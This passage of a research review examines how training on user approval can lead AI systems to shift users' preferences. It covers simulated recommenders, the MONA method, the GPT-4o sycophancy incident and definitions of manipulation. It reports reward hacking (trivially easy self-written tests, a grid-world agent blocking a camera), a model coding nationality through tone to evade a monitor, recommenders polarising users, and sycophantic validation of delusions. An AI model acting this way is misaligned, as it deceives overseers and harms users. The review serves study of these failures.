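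Companies add a similar layer of selection if they train each version of an assistant on single replies but release whichever version keeps the most users after a month. The release decision then selects for the assistant's effects on users over that month, even if nobody chose to optimize for long-term effects.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier investment. In the simple tests, it reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

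It did not work well in their simulated news service. There, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some drift, so the finding is that training increased it, and only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The audience also usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, which suggests that a service can raise approval without changing any individual, by losing the people who are hard to please.

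### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

Strict short-sightedness has an obvious cost, because many useful tasks take planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way for a person to supply the foresight. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each action is trained to maximise:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
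MONA: reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The overseer must judge each step without seeing its results. An agent can then learn a long plan only if each step looks promising to the overseer. If a plan works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, the agent gets no extra reward for it.

The team at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

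In another task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

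The third task was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice. The agent did so when trained with a long horizon, but not when trained with MONA.

None of these tasks includes a person whose preferences can change, so they provide only indirect evidence about users. In principle, MONA removes the reward for changing a user today to get better ratings next month, because next month's ratings don't count toward the reward for today's action. It doesn't prevent gains from influence within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues state that it can't fix ordinary sycophancy, and that an agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of a step. If the overseer is the user, someone like Bob who believes conspiracy theories would keep approving of them.

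The method also conflicts with the hindsight feedback that helped in the shopping study. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what a frozen copy of the model later decided, the coded summaries came back. They argue that overseers should rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacking by other means. But the shopping assistant exploited foresight, so hindsight seems better when the assistant can't affect the outcome. The case for foresight is stronger over long sequences, where the system has time to shape both the outcome and the judge.

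MONA also reduces performance, because it rules out both good and bad strategies that overseers fail to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on early 2025 systems and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

### Simulated recommenders that learned to change their users

The conspiracy example shows that influencing users can be the best policy, but training might not find that policy. Two studies of simulated recommenders tested whether training would find it.

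Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations to each user, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The service earns one point for each click. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strong left-winger, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation on social media, they assumed that an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

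A Q-learning recommender with a long horizon learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user this was. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. By the second half the user had become more left-wing, and the system recommended left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked. It used the same strategy on users not seen in training.

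In the middle phase, showing the strong left-winger a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers the expected clicks on that recommendation by 0.3. If 20 left-wing recommendations are still to come, the system gains clicks overall if the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The system hardly needed to polarise users, however. A simple rule that recommended sources at random for ten steps, then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Repeated training still produced the polarising strategy, even though a harmless one was nearly as rewarding. The small difference in rewards also suggests that a company might give up little by ruling out the polarising strategy.

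In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a less scripted kind of change. Users' preferences could point in any direction on a circle, and users gradually adopted preferences that the service seemed likely to satisfy. Users in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. All users started with similar preferences, away from the regions where a recommender could get the most engagement.

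The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They then scored the items users had chosen in two ways, by the users' preferences at the time and by the preferences they had started with. A third recommender had a long horizon but also earned reward for staying close to users' initial preferences and to those they would have developed with random recommendations:

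| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, rewarded for limiting change | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender gained 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' preferences toward one region of the circle. Judged by their original preferences, users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less, which is consistent with short horizons reducing influence without eliminating it.

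In both studies, the recommender could, by design, change users' preferences within a few dozen steps at most and increase its reward by doing so. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive. The simulations therefore show that ordinary algorithms find strategies for changing preferences when those strategies exist and are easy to reach. They don't show how often such strategies exist in real services, where preferences are far messier than three click rates or a point on a circle.

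### Memory

The notes that chat assistants keep on their users between conversations don't by themselves lengthen the optimisation horizon. If training scores each reply by the user's immediate reaction, it gives no extra reward for changing the user in a way that raises approval next month, however much the assistant remembers. But memory makes plans that span several conversations possible, which would matter if training also counted reactions in later conversations.

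So far, researchers have mostly studied whether memory makes models more agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, defines this problem as letting stored beliefs or traits affect an answer that should not depend on them. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's politics might slant its answer to a factual question about crime rates.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models given a memory profile of the user generally agreed with the user more. But profiles did not have this effect on Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at compiling them, and information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

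The way an assistant stores memories can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether models would give the correct answer after a simulated user had expressed a misconception in an earlier conversation. Across three memory systems and five language models, giving the model memories extracted from the old conversations led to more sycophancy than giving it the conversations themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that selects what to remember. One proposed remedy was to keep the assistant's side of the conversation, which suggests that the extracted memories had preserved the user's mistake but dropped the assistant's reply to it.

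None of this requires training on later approval. A model that tends to agree with users based on what it knows about them will agree more when it knows more. Still, an assistant that repeats people's views back to them in every conversation could entrench those views, much as scoring a system by the user's initial preferences does in theory.

### Weeks of use

Experiments that follow people for several weeks can show whether an assistant changes them, which single-session experiments can only hint at. The largest, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. In one study, a representative sample of Americans discussed personal dilemmas with an AI over three weeks. The sycophantic AI reliably made people feel good in the moment, but over the three weeks its users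 became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

In the terms of the Dynamic Reward MDP, this looks like a change in θ that would help the assistant. People who find their friends less satisfying may value a flattering assistant more, and use it more. The study gives evidence that people became less satisfied with their friends, but it is an inference that this leads them to approve more of the AI.

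*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tracked how often people asked an AI subjective questions about their own lives during a three-week study. Such use rose significantly among people with a sycophantic assistant (a correlation with time of 0.62, p = 0.03) but not among those with a balanced one (0.40, p = 0.19). However, a direct comparison of the trends across the study's conditions found no sign of a difference (p = 0.99), so the result doesn't show that sycophancy caused the rise. Use may grow with familiarity, whatever the assistant's style.

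*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, which also found no significant effect from the type of chatbot people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Because the trial did not assign the amount of use, loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as heavy use led to loneliness.

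Even a clear effect on users would not show that training had selected for it. The sycophancy experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers decided how each assistant would behave. An assistant can also become sycophantic because flattery wins immediate approval, and then change people over several weeks as a by-product. For training to have selected the behaviour for its long-term effect, the changed users must give more approval later, and training must use that later approval to reinforce the earlier replies.

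Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a definition that could separate these cases. A recommender exploits its influence on users if it behaves differently from one trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. In a simulator, a researcher can prevent recommendations from changing preferences and train again. A company can't do this with real users, but it could approximate the comparison by training two copies of an assistant on the same conversations. It would credit each reply with the user's later approval in one copy and only with the immediate reaction in the other. If the first copy changed its users more, the credit for later approval would be the likely reason. None of the studies of repeated use makes such a comparison, so the evidence that training selects for lasting changes in people still comes from simulations.

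## What real users reward, and what happened in deployed assistants

In the simulations of therapy, bookings and recommendations, researchers designed the users to reward harmful influence. Training on real people's approval should have similar effects only if real people also reward such influence.

Meta tested how its users respond to a model trained on their approval. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of three models, which differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that a user would give a response a heart. Each model answered at least a million prompts. Users gave hearts at a 9.7% higher rate with a small weight than with no weight, and at a 28% higher rate with a larger weight. Users usually give one heart per thousand messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about one extra heart in every 3,600 messages.

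The models' tone also became more positive and "bubbly", while their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. So users rewarded a change in tone that came with some loss of quality, though the test did not measure whether the cheerier models harmed anyone. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to retention. New users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week if hearts made up a ten-percentage-point larger share of their first-day messages, and 5% higher odds for the same increase in thumbs-up.

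### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The fullest first-hand account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the resulting model behaves.

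The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with memory changes and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what that signal was.

Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up/down ratings can shift a model from frank answers to flattering ones, even if the primary reward signal stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but two points lower on the user ratings. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on the ratings, the frank answer comes out 0.4 points ahead (0.8 − 0.4). With a 60/40 split, the flattering answer comes out 0.2 points ahead (0.8 − 0.6).

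Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' reports because users liked it.

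Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, which it tested on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

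OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

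OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might let volunteers try new models early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

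In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its longer account, OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

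### What the update does and doesn't show about cause

OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. In what it called an "early assessment", it said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened generally. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, and it has published no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company concluded more firmly in private that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

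Two other facts complicate this explanation. An OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the behaviour may therefore have come from instructions rather than training, which would also explain why OpenAI expected a new system prompt to help quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the March version's sycophancy and at most made an existing problem worse.

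Approval more clearly influenced the release decision. Users' reactions helped HH beat the other candidate versions and then outweighed the testers' doubts. Even a company that removed every thumbs-up from its training data could therefore end up with a sycophantic model, through the kind of selection between versions that Krueger and colleagues studied.

### How often models take the user's side

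GPT-4o was not unusual in siding with its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested 11 models on three sets of messages. They counted how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out answers that took no clear position:

| Messages | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
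|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | no comparison | 47% |

The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. For the advice requests, the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, and The Decoder reads these differences as 38 to 55 points. The average difference is 48 points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49% would have raised the rate only to 58%. The headline figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 points.

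The Reddit comparison is less informative than it looks. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts on which the verdict went against the author, and the models had to give a verdict without any explanation. The advice figures also cover only the answers that took a clear position, which for the typical model were 885 of 3,027.

The models are also dated. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, the tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, well before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

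### Whether people prefer it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the author to be wrong, and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the last, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows how the supportive version changed people's answers compared with the critical one:

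| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The remaining experiment told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. So an answer can still influence someone who gives it a low rating.

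These results show that people approve more of an AI that makes them less willing to apologise, which is close to what the simulations assumed. But in the live conversations, the alternative was a critical AI told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though some participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral answers as support. The experiments therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, but they don't show that people prefer it to fair advice.

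Two later studies included milder alternatives. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

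The studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), published in November, found a different pattern. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then either debated policy questions with one version or used it for feedback on their emails.

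They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, though their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. If this is typical, people punish frankness more than they reward extra flattery. Training on their ratings would then discourage a model from becoming more candid, without necessarily making it more sycophantic.

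Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could easily have missed a modest preference for flattery. Each participant also saw only one version, whereas the 500 people in the earlier experiment could compare three. A company that runs side-by-side comparisons may therefore detect a preference that separate ratings would not show.

### Ratings of real conversations

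Experiments like these last minutes and mostly concern minor matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations people chose to have with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They define a person as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could have one of these effects (disempowerment potential). For example, a conversation in which the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

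The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the users' own messages.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential for distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Distorted beliefs most often involved sycophantic validation and less often outright invention. Users usually asked for the responses they received, such as a verdict on a partner's character or the exact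 words of a message to send.

To see what people thought of such conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations:

| What might be distorted | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
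|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

This is the most direct evidence that real users approve of potentially harmful influence, and the pattern held across topics. But it doesn't show that users approved because of the harmful part. People choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult message may rate the conversation well just because they're grateful for the help.

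The low ratings in the last column seem to support the idea behind Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, that people judge advice better once they have seen the results. But part of the drop comes from the method. The researchers often identified actions that had gone against a user's values by looking for regret, as in "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who say this to an assistant are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

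The high ratings for distorted beliefs are more troubling. These users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most still held the belief and were pleased with the conversation. Collecting their ratings later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

Whether such approval changes a model depends on how developers use it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write that developers now also train on synthetic data derived from written principles, but that human feedback remains central. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering ones changed little. So it did not show the strong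 preference for disempowering answers that users' thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not select much against them either.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined over successive models. Both can be true, since people may bring more personal problems to an assistant that flatters them less.

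### How many users are vulnerable

Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to target users who made up 2% of the population. No study has measured what share of real users reward harmful answers, but there are estimates of related traits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. The company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

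None of these figures can substitute for the 2%. A user in a crisis may reject a harmful answer, and a healthy user may give a thumbs-up to flattery. The experiments suggest the latter, since most participants were presumably healthy. The gameable share could be far above 2% for ordinary flattery and far below it for encouragement of violence or drug use.

### Users who notice and object

Many users do not approve of sycophancy. Users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked HH, but the company's most vocal users hated it within days. Perhaps flattery pleases people only until they recognise it. The test group may also have included the same critics, and averaging the results may have hidden their complaints.

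*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people talk about sycophancy on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Its dataset contains 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users had devised their own tests for sycophancy. Some proposed a deliberately bad business plan to see whether ChatGPT would object, while others asked a rival assistant the same question or posed as a different person.

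After noticing the flattery, some users learned to skip over it. Others wrote standing instructions for ChatGPT to challenge them, a subject that came up in about 8% of the discussions. Some switched to a competitor or stopped asking AI for personal advice. One user abandoned a project after concluding that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

Yet about as many discussions were positive about sycophancy (9.96%) as negative (9.46%). Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma valued the affirmation, and a few credited it with saving their lives. These percentages are rough because Noshin and colleagues counted emotional words automatically. They also searched for terms related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who had already noticed it. Users who mistake flattery for an honest assessment have no reason to complain about it and would still reward it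 in their ratings.

If people penalise only the flattery they recognise, their complaints can only partly correct a model. Training on their feedback should remove effusive praise sooner than quiet agreement, so the resulting model would irritate people less but could mislead them just as much.

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid sycophancy. The April update embarrassed OpenAI, and by November 2025 the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Users who can't trust an assistant's praise may switch to another assistant. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, which suggests that these reasons can outweigh the commercial appeal of flattery.

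But the incentives conflicted. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

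When OpenAI eventually announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who missed the model's warmth. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune estimated was about 100,000 people.

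## When influence on a user counts as manipulation

An AI assistant can change what users believe and earn their approval by helping them, as a good teacher or therapist does, so a detector needs some other criterion to separate manipulation from help. Researchers disagree about what that should be. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour over several turns of conversation, counts influence as manipulation only if it is both strategic and covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features of manipulation, such as a hidden aim or the exploitation of a weakness, but doesn't require an act to have all of them.

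### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe possible definitions of manipulation using four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition, because each feature is hard to measure or justify.

Incentive is the easiest criterion for a developer to test, because the developer can change the reward, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. But incentive alone doesn't determine whether a particular reply is manipulative. An AI maths tutor rewarded for its students' exam results has a legitimate incentive to change what they believe. A model can also manipulate users without any incentive to do so, by copying manipulative human writing from its training data.

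Intent is the most disputed mark of manipulation. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test that needs no access to a system's internal workings. An agent intended an outcome if it would have found another action just as acceptable, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Someone who burns down their garage for the insurance money intended to get the money, because they would not have lit the fire if they were going to get it anyway. If the fire also destroys a neighbour's car, they didn't intend that, because they would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

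When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it urged them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. But the test can give wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but more plausibly the added sentence changed how the model interpreted the request or which of its goals took priority.

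A trained reflex could also pass, if the word "ambulance" cues a different answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. They argue that today's language models may not have beliefs and goals definite enough to settle such questions. They also point out that developers can measure and reduce sycophancy without answering these questions.

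Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, meaning that people are to some degree unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They class influence that people notice and accept as persuasion, and influence that people notice but don't accept as coercion. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging and threats to withdraw a friendship as examples of manipulation, and both are done openly. A companion chatbot that produced hurt messages whenever its user tried to leave would also be influencing the user mostly in the open.

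Covertness is also hard to measure. People may misunderstand what a system did, or a researcher's suggestion may lead them to agree that it influenced them. Checking the model's statements for falsehoods helps, but true statements can mislead too. For example, mentioning some recent crashes may be enough to keep someone off a plane.

Harm matters most to users, but whether influence is harmful depends on what counts as harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes process harm, which occurs whenever someone bypasses a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which may follow. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Making donation the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. This bypasses their reasoning,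 but many would call the outcome good.

### Compared with what?

To judge whether a change harmed someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise and whose preferences should decide. Carroll and colleagues compare several answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using their model of a person whose scores depend on a changing cognitive state.

One option, which they call natural shifts, is to score each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the system had done nothing. Under this rule, a system has no reason to turn Bob, the user in their conspiracy example, into a believer. If he starts as a believer, it can gain by showing him one last conspiracy theory, but then it should stop, because without the system he would have returned to his original views.

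The flaw is that people may not develop well on their own. If someone would have become more extreme anyway, the system serves the more extreme person they would have become. Under the rule, a system also gets no credit for helping people develop better than they would have without it. For a news feed, "doing nothing" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all.

Everitt and colleagues propose a related method called counterfactual reward. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then optimizes that function. In their grid world, an agent following the harmless policy would walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, which mistakenly rewards rocks, so it collects diamonds. But the agent may ignore a user's genuine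 change of mind if the harmless policy would not have prompted it. It also has to predict how the user would have reacted to events that did not happen.

A stricter rule bans all influence on the person. The system may do whatever pleases them most, as long as the probabilities of their cognitive states stay exactly as they would have been without the system. This would rule out teaching, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the system can only do nothing.

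One could instead pick a privileged set of values, such as what the person would want without their cognitive biases, and score everything by those. This allows beneficial influence, but someone has to choose the values. Even well-chosen values can lead the system to push people away from those same values, as with the man who longed to be a poet.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts influence only if every version of the person does. A policy passes if, for each cognitive state θ the person could reach,

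expected total score under θ ≥ expected total score under θ if the system does nothing

Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This correctly rejects influence that only makes someone a more generous judge, since in that example both the ordinary and the altered person prefer to be left alone. But each version can veto a policy, so when they disagree strongly, only doing nothing passes. The original Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory, which seems right, though a student who hates algebra could also veto every algebra lesson.

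### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences, without deciding which preferences are best. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

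Let a be the system's action, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state, with a subscript for the action that produced it. Then

ordinary objective: U(a, Zₐ)
path-specific objective: U(a, Z_ā)

The action still earns reward through its other effects, but the reward is calculated using the delicate state that would have followed from the default action, so it excludes anything the system gains by changing that state.

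In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes them into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if they were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If they fall in by accident, it takes the short way, because it ignores only the changes it might cause.

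Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, since earning loyalty through good recommendations seems fair. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because even random recommendations change people's interests in this simulation.

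So the method removes an incentive to influence people but does not prevent the influence. It makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do much damage. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) identifies a worse problem. It describes a mobile game that matches new players with a skilled opponent who has a flashy, expensive sword, so that the players lose and buy the sword. A designer could make the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the sword had not changed. But if that opinion is correlated with something else that affects purchases, such as what the player learns about the game, the system can still learn to act as though it were manipulating the opinion.

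Over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish how much reward flows through the delicate state, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to make an ethical choice about what counts as delicate.

### The reluctant patient

Suppose a user has had chest pain for a week but doesn't want to see a doctor because they think it is indigestion and they hate clinics. The assistant could persuade them to go by honestly explaining why such pain needs checking, or by inventing a frightening death rate. Either way, the user goes, the doctor finds a treatable heart problem, and the user is grateful.

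| Criterion | Honest explanation | Invented death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Present if training counts the later gratitude | Same |
| Intent to get the user to a doctor | Present if the urging stops once a visit is certain | Same |
| Covertness | Absent | Present |
| Harm in the outcome | Absent | Absent |
| Harm in the process | Absent | Present |
| Natural shifts | Against, unless the user would have come round anyway | Same |
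| Counterfactual reward | Depends on the harmless policy | Same |
| Ban on any change | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Health as the privileged value | Allowed | Allowed |
| ParetoUD | Forbidden if the reluctant user would rather be left alone | Same |
| Path-specific objective, with beliefs as delicate | Persuasion earns nothing | Same |

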